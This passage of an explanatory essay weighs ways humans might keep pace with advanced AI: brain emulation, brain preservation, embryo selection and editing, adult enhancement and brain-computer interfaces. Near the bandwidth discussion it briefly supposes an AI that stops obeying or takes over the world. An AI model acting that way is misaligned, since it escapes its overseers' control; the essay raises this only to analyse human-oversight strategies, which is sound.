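The memo's total estimate is six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. The six-month schedule would require several times as many microscopes because it leaves so little time for the scan.

These estimates also assume that a superintelligence couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan. The author argues that a scanner would have to extract an enormous amount of information from every part of the brain, and that no known signal could carry it out of living tissue fast enough without doing damage. The argument is reasonable given known physics, but the author admits to not having thought hard about alternatives such as tiny robots. Gradual replacement, which gives a person a better claim to have survived, would need something like those robots. The memo's year would therefore be enough only for a destructive scan, which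 many philosophers think would kill the patient.

A mistake in the rules for synapses could also change the person. Antidepressants and lack of sleep affect how people feel and remember, though they leave the brain's wiring largely intact. The memo suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules might end up like someone permanently on drugs. A short conversation might not reveal the problem, and a test long enough to reveal it would add to the wait.

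A year's wait would not necessarily prevent uploading. If people kept control of their machines for that long, they could order the research and upload afterwards. But uploading would then depend on having already controlled superintelligence, so it could not be the means of controlling it.

### How many uploads could run, and how fast

The memo estimates that running one emulation at normal human speed would also require 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure, and cost about $40,000 an hour. Memory determines the number of chips, because they must store the state of some 170 trillion synapses. The central figure assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, which nobody has shown. Keeping them all would double the number of chips.

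The memo calculates that the world's forecast computing power at the end of 2026, equal to 40 million H100s, could run 2,000 emulations, or 20 if only one per cent of it were used. Running all eight billion people would take 160 trillion H100s, four million times the forecast stock, which would take 22 years to reach if the stock doubled every year. Better software could shorten this, perhaps by a lot, since some estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities are far lower than the amount needed to imitate its biology. But a simplified program that produced the same behaviour might be only a simulation of the person.

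The first uploads would also be slow compared with other AI. An upload would run on thousands of chips, which would have to exchange results after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At five times human speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds for each step, and calculating the neurons' behaviour would take about 11 of them. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, too little even for that calculation. Andregg hopes that uploads will "keep up with AI", and points out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. On these figures, though, uploading alone would not let anyone match a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. Chalmers said that integration requires uploading followed by enhancement, and the enhancement would have to provide almost all of the speed.

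### Making uploads before other AI

Some writers have hoped that uploads would be the first human-level AI. Chalmers preferred AI based on humans because it would probably share their basic values, and early uploads might then guide how anything more intelligent was developed. Getting uploads first would require a research programme that people could plan and fund, and Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap made emulation look like one. Andregg now argues similarly that uploads would be aligned with human values because they would have a person's memories, relationships and moral intuitions.

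Bostrom himself later raised the serious objection that researchers would learn useful things about the brain long before they could copy one. If they discovered how the cortex learns ten years before they could scan a whole cortex, AI companies could use the discovery at once, without needing anyone's memories or values. Trying to develop uploads first would then have produced a non-human AI sooner, and people might understand it less well than an AI designed from scratch.

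An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, says that the research is dangerous when between 5% and 95% of the problems have been solved, and that any given project is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish. In a reply on LessWrong, another contributor agrees about emulation research in general but makes an exception for connectomes, which are maps of a brain's wiring. The exception is plausible because such a map contains much of what is particular to one brain and does not directly reveal a learning method that a company could use.

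Bostrom's objection matters less now because AI has advanced so far with little help from neuroscience. The LessWrong memo lists the main innovations behind today's systems and finds that most owe little or nothing to the study of the brain. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year remaining until advanced AI arrives. That estimate could be badly wrong if progress stalled and the missing idea turned out to come from studying the brain, though the memo's high estimate is still only four days per year.

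The same progress has weakened the strategy much more than the objection. If other AI is a few years away and a human scan is decades away, uploads can't come first unless governments stop other AI from advancing. The memo treats such a pause as the best case for funding emulation now, but calculates that the benefit would be small. A faster start would matter little if the pause was certain to last, since uploads would arrive eventually, or if it was about to collapse, since they would be too late anyway. It helps only if the pause would have ended in the short interval between when uploads would arrive with the funding and when they would arrive without it. The memo estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months out of twelve, which raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point even if the pause has the most favourable expected length.

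That calculation covers only money spent before advanced AI exists. A government that expected a thirty-year pause would have a much better reason to fund emulation, since it could complete the slow work on mice before risking a human brain. It would still need to upload particular, trustworthy people, because a generic emulation assembled from many brains would have no moral record to check.

### Preserving a brain until the technique exists

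People who expect to die before brain emulation arrives could try having their brains preserved until it does. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) mentions freezing brains in liquid nitrogen. In the usual form, called cryonics, a team replaces a person's blood just after death with a kind of antifreeze, which limits damage from ice, and then stores the head or whole body at about −196 °C. The customer hopes to be revived or scanned later.

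Chemical fixation uses a preservative such as glutaraldehyde to lock the brain's proteins in place. This keeps the brain's structure stable but makes revival impossible by any known means. Fixation is therefore a poor choice for anyone who believes that a scan would produce only a copy, though people who are happy to be scanned may prefer it.

Fixation can preserve the brain's wiring. Connectome laboratories fix brains before slicing them, and they have traced neurons through a fly's entire brain and nerve cord and through a cubic millimetre of human cortex. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a Brain Preservation Foundation prize for combining fixation with cold storage in a whole pig's brain, whose synapses remained visible under an electron microscope. These results come from tissue that experts prepared under controlled conditions. When a person dies unexpectedly, the brain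 may go without oxygen for hours before fixation begins, and the damage could be much worse.

It is less clear whether the preserved structure contains everything an emulation needs. Nobody can record activity from a preserved brain, so engineers would have to infer the strength of every synapse from its shape and whatever molecules had survived. Emulating a mouse poses the same unsolved problem. Researchers could test whether the structure is enough by training a mouse, preserving its brain, and checking whether an emulation remembers the training.

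The brain would also have to remain in storage until someone solved the problem. If the storage company has a 1% chance of failing each year, the brain has a 47% chance of lasting 75 years. After that, someone would have to pay for the scan. Even if each of the memo's 16,000 microscopes lasted long enough to scan four brains, the equipment alone would cost about $1 billion per person. The price may fall a great deal by then, but a preserved person can't earn money or bargain, and would depend on the people or machines of that time.

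## Biological enhancement and the years it takes

Biological enhancement uses genes, cells or drugs and keeps the living brain, so it avoids the question of whether an upload is the same person. Parents can already pay to choose embryos with higher predicted intelligence, but the expected gains are small. The methods that might take people beyond the normal human range are unproven, and most of them are meant for embryos, which take about twenty years to become adults.

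### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The couple then chooses which embryo to transfer. The American company Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

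A simple formula gives the expected gain over an embryo chosen at random:

expected gain = i(n) × r × s

Here i(n) is the expected best of n draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. r is the correlation between the score and the trait within families, and s is the trait's standard deviation among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population and about 10.6 among siblings, if half of the variance lies within families.

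The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman worked through an idealised case in 2014. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) recounts that they assumed the genetic differences among a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. They also assumed that the score captured all of these differences. In the formula, r × s is then 7.5, so r is about 0.71. Choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

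Real scores are less accurate than the idealised one, which explains half of the variation among siblings. One company tested its score on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings and found an r of about 0.45, after correcting for errors in the intelligence tests, so its score explains about a fifth of the variation. The gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or about 7.3 points.

Companies have to test their scores on siblings because a variant can appear to raise intelligence just because it is common in prosperous families. Such a variant is useless for choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies of many traits contained this kind of error.

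Other estimates of the gain also depend mainly on r. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from 2016 and 2017 to put the upper limit at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6, because a large study of siblings suggested that even an ideal score would explain only 14% of the variation in IQ.

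| Estimate | Share of variation among siblings explained | r | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's idealised case | 50% | 0.71 | 11.5 points |
| Gwern's upper limit | 33% | 0.57 | 9 points |
| Company's score, corrected for test errors | 20% | 0.45 | 7.3 points |
| *Science fictions*, upper limit | 14% | 0.37 | 6 points |
| Company's score, uncorrected | 13% | 0.36 | 5.8 points |

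The company and its sceptics therefore disagree less than they seem to, since most of the gap comes from correcting for the test's unreliability. The correction is reasonable, because parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of a test that takes a few minutes, but its size depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test is. The company also keeps secret how it builds the score, so outsiders can't check the score's accuracy.

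Advertising can make the gains look larger. Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the gain over an average one is only about 7 points. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that the company had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

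Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. With the company's corrected score, going from ten embryos to a hundred would raise the gain from 7.3 points to about 12, and *Science fictions* describes even ten healthy embryos as optimistic. Across a large population, a gain of 7.3 points would mean that about five children in 1,000 had an IQ above 145, instead of one or two. But their intelligence would still be within the existing human range. The first children born after this kind of screening are too young for anyone to have measured its effect on adults.

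### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom described four steps:

1. Score a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

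Five rounds at 7 points each would add 35 points in two and a half years, though the gains would shrink as the embryos became more alike. Nobody can yet make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which *Iterated embryo selection* calls the main technical obstacle. Researchers have done this with mouse cells and bred healthy pups. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to the couple who raised it.

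Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes this kind of research, compares the methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He favours related techniques that would select among chromosomes, or among cells that are dividing to form eggs and sperm. He estimates very roughly that these could raise an embryo's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, for $100,000 and in a few months. Existing scores explain at least a ninth of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ, which is the square root of that share, is at least one third. At a correlation of one third, raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

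That calculation assumes the score still works far outside the range of people who have ever lived. The finished cell would also need the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Without them, an embryo may not develop normally. Benson-Tilsen regards getting these marks right as the main unsolved problem.

### Editing embryos

Editing can introduce variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, which he had altered to try to make the children resistant to HIV. All three children born from his experiments were healthy six years later, according to *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a company that works on embryo editing.

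Newer tools are more precise. In June 2026, Tangermann reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage (*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026). They used base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA and often works better than earlier methods, according to The Irish Times (*Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

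Raising intelligence would require many more edits than repairing a single disease gene. *How to Make Superbabies* projects that 500 edits could add about 50 IQ points, but puts the practical limit in an embryo at perhaps five. Too many editing molecules would kill the cell, and edits made after it divides may reach only part of the body. Even if the best edits each added a full IQ point, five would add less than ordinary embryo selection.

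The essay proposes solving this by editing stem cells in a dish, checking the results, discarding damaged cells, repeating, and then turning a finished cell into an embryo. It relies partly on a 2023 paper by Sergiy Velychko and colleagues, who changed one amino acid in a protein used to make stem cells. The resulting cells seemed able to develop into a complete animal. Nobody has yet grown a child from an edited stem cell.

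Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. Suppose variant A improves memory, and people who carry it usually also carry a nearby variant B, which does nothing. A score based on B can still help parents choose between embryos, but adding B to an embryo would have no effect. Researchers would therefore have to identify hundreds of variants that cause the differences.

### Changing an adult brain

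Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. One proposal is to edit genes in living brain cells. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit at two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects much weaker effects than in embryos because many relevant genes are no longer active in adults, the best periods for learning have passed, and the editing molecules would miss many cells. The molecules can also damage DNA.

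Doctors have already used gene editing to treat people after birth. In 2025 a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder recovered after receiving customised base editors, according to The Irish Times. That treatment targeted the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain, and no trial has tested gene editing as a way to raise a healthy adult's intelligence.

Surgeons might instead transplant more than 100 million new neurons. There is some evidence that lab-grown human brain tissue can connect to a mouse's brain, but none that extra tissue would make a healthy person more intelligent. Another idea is to use signalling molecules to restore a childlike capacity for learning in adults, though Benson-Tilsen had not studied it enough to know whether it made sense.

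Drugs and brain stimulation are much easier to try. In trials, stimulants such as modafinil have produced small improvements on some tasks in healthy adults, while magnetic and electrical stimulation have had mixed results. Benson-Tilsen dismisses most of these methods as "weaksauce". He suggests that magnetic stimulation might remove something that holds a person back but probably would not raise the limit on insight, because people sometimes reach their peak without it. This is plausible, but it is a guess rather than an experimental result.

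Methods for adults might not arrive any sooner than methods for embryos. Researchers can learn which genes matter by studying millions of people, but they have no comparable record of experimental brain treatments. A team might treat a volunteer, wait a year and learn only that one treatment had failed. If a successful treatment required ten experiments in a row and each took two years, a child selected as an embryo at the start would be an adult by the end. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project on adults if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project, because it could test many approaches at once.

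### Whether enhanced children would grow up in time

A couple who select an embryo in December 2026 could have a baby in September 2027. The child would turn 21 in 2048 and might finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. If a stronger method needed ten more years of development, the first people to benefit would become adults in the late 2050s. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, so even today's weak method could be two decades too late. People who are already alive would benefit from embryo methods only through whatever the enhanced generation might do for them.

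Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this objection in an *FAQ* about whether advanced AI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help. He says engineering embryos is "almost totally useless" if AI capable of improving itself and taking over the world arrives within 15 years. But he thinks few people have good reason to be confident that it will. He argues that current systems mostly reproduce skills that humans have already demonstrated, and are still much worse than people at forming new concepts. A commenter replies that AI can learn new skills by training on tasks that the people who set them couldn't do.

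His main reply is that even a small chance of a late transition can justify the work. Suppose more intelligent people would eventually find a way to avoid catastrophe, and faster research would let them do so in 40 years rather than 50. The benefit is the chance that dangerous AI would have arrived during the ten years between. Benson-Tilsen calculates this benefit for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the table adds a 20% case.

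| Chance each year that dangerous AI arrives | Chance it has not arrived after 20 years | Chance it has not arrived after 40 years | Chance it arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The reply is fairly strong if the yearly chance is 5% and almost worthless if it is 20%. But assuming a constant yearly chance makes late dates seem less likely than they are. If AI had still not taken over by 2045, most people would conclude that something was holding it back and lower their estimate for the following year.

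Someone could instead be 90% sure that dangerous AI will arrive within 15 years, and give the remaining 10% to a slow world in which it has a 3% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is then about 0.8%. If the alternative is human extinction, that chance would be very valuable, but the benefit depends on the research saving ten years and the enhanced people succeeding. If they had a one-in-four chance of success, the benefit would fall to 0.2 percentage points. Raising it to one percentage point would require giving the slow world a probability of about 50%.

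Delaying AI would raise that probability directly, so some writers propose halting AI and enhancing humans first. Benson-Tilsen points out that producing enhanced humans a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause by a year. A ten-year pause followed by rapid AI progress would not give today's embryos time to grow up.

Benson-Tilsen describes enhancement as the only way forward for humanity and argues against some alternatives. He thinks people today can't solve the philosophical problems of making superintelligence safe in the time available. He considers brain emulation too dangerous because partial success could speed up AI and an imperfect copy might have distorted values. In the later FAQ, he makes the more modest claim that enhancement is among the best ways to reduce the risk. This fits his reasoning better, since he also hopes for restrictions on AI, which might hold for a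 long time.

### A biological intelligence explosion

The co-evolution David Pearce favours would amount to an intelligence explosion among biological minds. People would edit single genes at first, then clusters, and eventually hundreds at a time, and use their improved minds to design better edits for themselves and their children. The process resembles the one Good described for machines.

Biological enhancement would be slow if every generation had to grow up and train before it could improve the next, because each cycle would take about 25 years. The first enhanced researchers might start work around 2050, the second generation around 2075 and the third around 2100.

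Iterated selection could combine several generations of genetic change in one laboratory project, but it wouldn't speed up this loop. No one is born between rounds, so the same unenhanced scientists do all the designing, and the result would be one large step rather than an explosion. Editing adults could shorten the cycle, but Benson-Tilsen's limit of 45 points would apply to such editing unless the enhanced adults found a better method.

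Vinge thought that biology would fall behind. In his 2010 talk, he said that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" as a route to greater intelligence. He also said that there are only a few billion people, while the machines in the networks connecting them have "a lot more headroom". He did not develop either remark into an argument, but the facts support him, since neurons are slow and the skull limits the brain's size, while engineers can add processors to a computer centre within months.

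Even unconscious machines could transform the world long before the third generation of enhanced humans grew up, so Pearce's theory of consciousness doesn't solve the problem of speed. Vinge offers a more realistic hope for biology. He suggests that people with early enhancements might keep up with the first stages of the change and perhaps influence them.

### Safety, inequality and consent

Embryo selection adds little genetic risk because the couple could have had any of the embryos without it. A score for intelligence might still favour variants that cause illness. The company that tested its score on siblings also checked whether the score was linked to 20 psychological traits in children. The links it found were mostly good. Higher scores went with fewer symptoms of ADHD, for example, and with no significant increase in autistic traits. These results cover only the ordinary human range.

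Hundreds of edits could take a child far outside that range. A commenter on the FAQ objects that geneticists have measured only small effects, one variant at a time, and can't assume that these simply add up. *How to Make Superbabies* cites chickens in reply. Breeders have increased their weight by about 40 standard deviations, mostly by bringing together variants that already existed. Modern chickens are not very healthy, which the essay blames on breeders who cared more about meat. But breeders could also discard birds that turned out badly and try again over many generations, which nobody could do with children.

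Evolution also gives us a reason to expect hidden drawbacks. If a simple genetic change made people more intelligent without any disadvantage, it would probably have spread already. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the old disadvantages no longer matter. A brain that burned 200 extra calories a day could have been fatal in a famine, but does little harm where food is cheap. This reply doesn't apply to every trait. Some variants that cause autoimmune disease also protect against plagues, so removing them from everyone could be disastrous in a future epidemic.

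D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Demand could be high, since 61% of people in a survey described by Dolan (2026) in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

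Benson-Tilsen hopes that better technology will make enhancement cheap, and wants research to make the scores work for people of every ancestry. At present they don't work equally well. The effect of the company's score was 66% as large among African Americans as among Americans of European descent, and 59% as large among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample was small. Even if a government paid for everyone's screening, some families would benefit more than others.

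Other critics see a likeness to eugenics. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics let states and experts decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to decide for their own children, under rules that protect them from pressure. This answers the fear of state coercion well, but it is less reassuring about what parents will choose. Parents can share their society's prejudices, and Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) that screening companies already press them to help their children compete.

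The child can't consent to any of this. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents could also choose genes that make the child exceptionally healthy and sane, but a benefit isn't consent. A better reply is that nobody consents to their genes. With embryo selection, a different choice would have produced a different child, so the one who is born can't complain of having been made worse off. An edited child might have a stronger complaint, because the same embryo could have developed without the edits.

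Parents who wanted their child to help save the world from AI might also find that the child preferred to do something else. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if enough families use the technology, some of the children will happen to have the wisdom and persistence the work requires.

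## Merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces could let adults add AI to the brains they already have, without waiting for enhanced children to grow up. Implants now let paralysed people control computers and speak, but they offer a healthy person little that a keyboard or microphone doesn't. Supporters of merging expect much more from later devices. They argue mainly that people are falling behind AI because information moves in and out of the brain too slowly.

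### Four meanings of merging

Writers use the word "merging" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | How it works | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of devices | A person relies on a phone or chatbot through the eyes, ears and hands | Part of everyday life |
| Command interface | A device reads brain signals, and software turns them into clicks or words | In trials, mostly with paralysed people |
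| Two-way link | Outside computers also send signals into the brain, so a person might recall a fact from them as if from memory | Only simple stimulation, such as cochlear implants for hearing |
| Mostly artificial hybrid | The living brain remains, but most of the thinking happens in the computers attached to it | Does not exist |

Only a two-way link or a hybrid would make a brain and an AI work as one system.

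*The Merge*, a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, uses the word "merge" most loosely. Altman thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He thought it might continue with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, wants a two-way link between the brain and AI. In a 2017 interview quoted in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), he said that if the symbiosis were tight enough, AI would no longer be "other" and would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The limbic system is a group of older brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, while the cortex does most of the planning and reasoning. Musk's comparison suggests that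 people would supply the motivation and AI much of the intelligence.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil forecast that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect neurons to computers, making human intelligence a hybrid of biological and artificial. The artificial part would keep doubling in power while the biological part stayed much the same, so the artificial part would eventually dominate. He repeats the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he predicts that tiny robots will link the cortex to the cloud during the 2030s and that people will expand their intelligence about a millionfold by 2045.

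Altman favored a merger because he thought two species that both want to be dominant will fight. He preferred "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He guessed that humans would either start digital intelligence off and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. He briefly dismissed refusal because he thought science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. He gave no argument against living beside machines that have no wish to dominate.

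Altman's argument also doesn't show that anyone needs electrodes, because teammates can have separate brains. An AI wired into a woman's cortex might care far less about her than one in a distant data centre. The outcome he wants depends mainly on how people design the machines. If only some people merged, the war that de Garis predicted between Cyborgs and Terrans could still happen.

### The bandwidth argument

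Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" with AI because communicating through fingers is too slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him describing a high-bandwidth interface as Neuralink's long-term purpose.

1. People will fall behind AI mainly because they take in and give out information slowly.
2. An implant can make the channel between brain and computer much faster.
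3. With a fast enough channel, people will keep up with AI.

Engineers measure such channels in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, but conveys only about 10 bits a second because English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit. At the same one bit per character, and four characters per token (word fragment), an AI model writing at a fairly ordinary speed of 100 tokens a second produces 400 bits a second. A company can run thousands of copies of the model at once.

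So the gap in output is real, but slow fingers don't seem to cause it. Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it straight away. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards reached 18 bits a second. All the activities they list, from reading to the computer game StarCraft, fall between about 5 and 50 bits a second.

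Zheng and Meister conclude that human thought runs at roughly 10 bits a second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate, so he could use a telephone instead of a brain-computer interface.

Their prediction is less secure than their measurements. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that these studies tested people doing ordinary tasks with their natural bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the muscles. But people who solve Rubik's Cubes blindfolded spend about as long looking at the cube beforehand as they do turning it. If slow hands were holding back a fast mind, the looking should take much less time than the turning.

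### How fast implants are

In October, *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Neuralink's fastest trial participant, who can't use a mouse, had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second. The rate reflects how quickly and accurately the person selects targets on a screen. People without paralysis usually manage 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Neuralink's figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so the participant was slightly faster than a typical mouse user at this task.

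In 2024 Musk forecast that Neuralink would beat the existing data-rate record by orders of magnitude in the years to come, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The record is still far short of that. The best result in a 2017 Stanford study was 3.7 bits a second, so the record has roughly tripled in nine years. At that pace, it would reach 100 bits a second in the mid-2040s. Two results are a weak basis for a trend, but progress appears much slower than in AI, where time horizons (the length of tasks AI systems can complete) are now doubling in less than four months.

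A bit of cursor control also conveys less than a bit of text, because picking one of 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7 bits, but the letter adds only about one bit of information to an English sentence. At 11.32 bits a second, someone could pick about 2.4 letters a second, or 29 words a minute. Software that predicts words could raise this rate, but a person giving a talk speaks at about 160 words a minute.

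Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports the highest figure, more than 200 bits a second, for the company's implant in sheep. Researchers played sequences of tones to the animals, and software identified the tones from activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. The experiment shows that the hardware can carry far more than 10 bits a second. But all the information came from the loudspeaker, so it doesn't show that a brain can produce deliberate messages at that rate.

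Less invasive devices transmit information more slowly. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) estimate about 10 bits a second for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for devices inside a blood vessel.

Jiang expects brain-computer interfaces to bring real gains by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, but expects diminishing returns from better hardware after that, because the user still has to form and confirm each intention. An interface might record a huge amount of neural activity, but software can decode only part of it, and the person may intend to express only a little of that part. A word can be active in someone's brain while she is still choosing between several, or after she has decided to keep quiet. Decoding that word would give the computer more information about her without helping her communicate.

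Sending information into the brain is harder still. In 1993 Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that plugging into the optic nerve might provide about a million. But engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place a vast web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would be far more difficult. Vinge was certain that simply inserting a grid of fast receivers wouldn't work, and he suggested trying it in animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the grid. If the grid has to be in place while the brain develops, people who are already adults will never have such a channel.

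Even a perfect channel might not transfer skills. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and sense of touch, which she has spent years learning to use together. Stimulation might help her learn faster, but she would probably still have to practise.

### Whether a faster channel would be enough

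Even if engineers solved all these problems, only the AI would keep improving. The next table shows how much of the combined output would come from the person, assuming the AI starts at 400 bits a second.

| Person's rate | Share at the start | After AI output doubles 5 times | After AI output doubles 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits a second | 2.4% | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 40 bits a second | 9% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
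| 1,000 bits a second | 71% | 7% | 0.2% |

Making the channel a hundred times as fast offsets fewer than seven doublings. Hutter made the same point about enhanced brains, whose biological part he expected to become superfluous. Kurzweil also predicts that the biological part will become superfluous, but he doesn't consider this an objection because he regards the artificial part as belonging to the person. Whether he is right depends on whether a person can survive the gradual replacement of most of her mind.

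People who contribute only a small share of the bits could still have a large influence, just as a ship's captain might give only a few orders an hour and still decide where the ship goes. Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests a similar arrangement, in which people could choose the goals and leave most of the thinking to the machines.

If people only need to choose an AI's goals, they don't need an implant, because speech is already fast enough. If they are supposed to do a fair share of the thinking, no channel will be fast enough for long. Choosing the goals also matters only as long as the AI obeys. An implant can carry orders to an AI but can't make the AI follow them, so Good's proviso that the machine must be docile applies to merged people as well.

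### Human-computer chess teams

Chess shows what can happen to a partnership between a person and a computer when the computer keeps improving. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments. He wanted to see how a person could use a program's power "to get something even better".

Teams of humans and computers did well at chess at first. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a computer's help. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with the computers they drew 3–3. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and were very good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Kasparov later wrote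 that teams in the event had dominated even the strongest computers playing alone.

Human-engine chess teams still seemed to have an advantage over engines alone in the early 2010s, but it has since disappeared or become too small to matter. Engines are now so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games end in draws. Tournaments between teams and unaided engines have become rare, so nobody can say exactly when the advantage ended.

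A faster link between player and computer would not have kept the humans in human-computer chess teams useful. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. A person can convey that much in half a second, and the players had minutes. They stopped helping because they had nothing useful left to add, which is strong evidence against the first step of the bandwidth argument, at least in chess.

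People may stay useful for longer in other work than in chess. Winning at chess is clearly defined, but an architect has to find out what a family wants from a house, and the family has information about itself that the computer lacks. In software, most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed some human help in October 2026. Merging could therefore be worthwhile for a time (less than twenty years in chess) without being a permanent way to keep up.

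### The devices of 2026

Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay. A surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh had previously tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he could move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The device reads commands from his brain and adds no intelligence to it, although Vance presents him as having AI fused into his brain.

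Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and reached its 26th in June, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). Recorded brain signals drift, so the software that interprets them becomes less accurate and users have to recalibrate it. Antipov reports that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some users then needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

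Other implants restore language. A man with the paralysing disease ALS has used one from the University of California, Davis, at home for two years without researchers present. It conveys his speech with 99% accuracy and lets him work full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Another device turns attempted finger movements into typing. One participant reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong (Scientific American, *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*). Neuralink has also begun turning imagined speech into audible words (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

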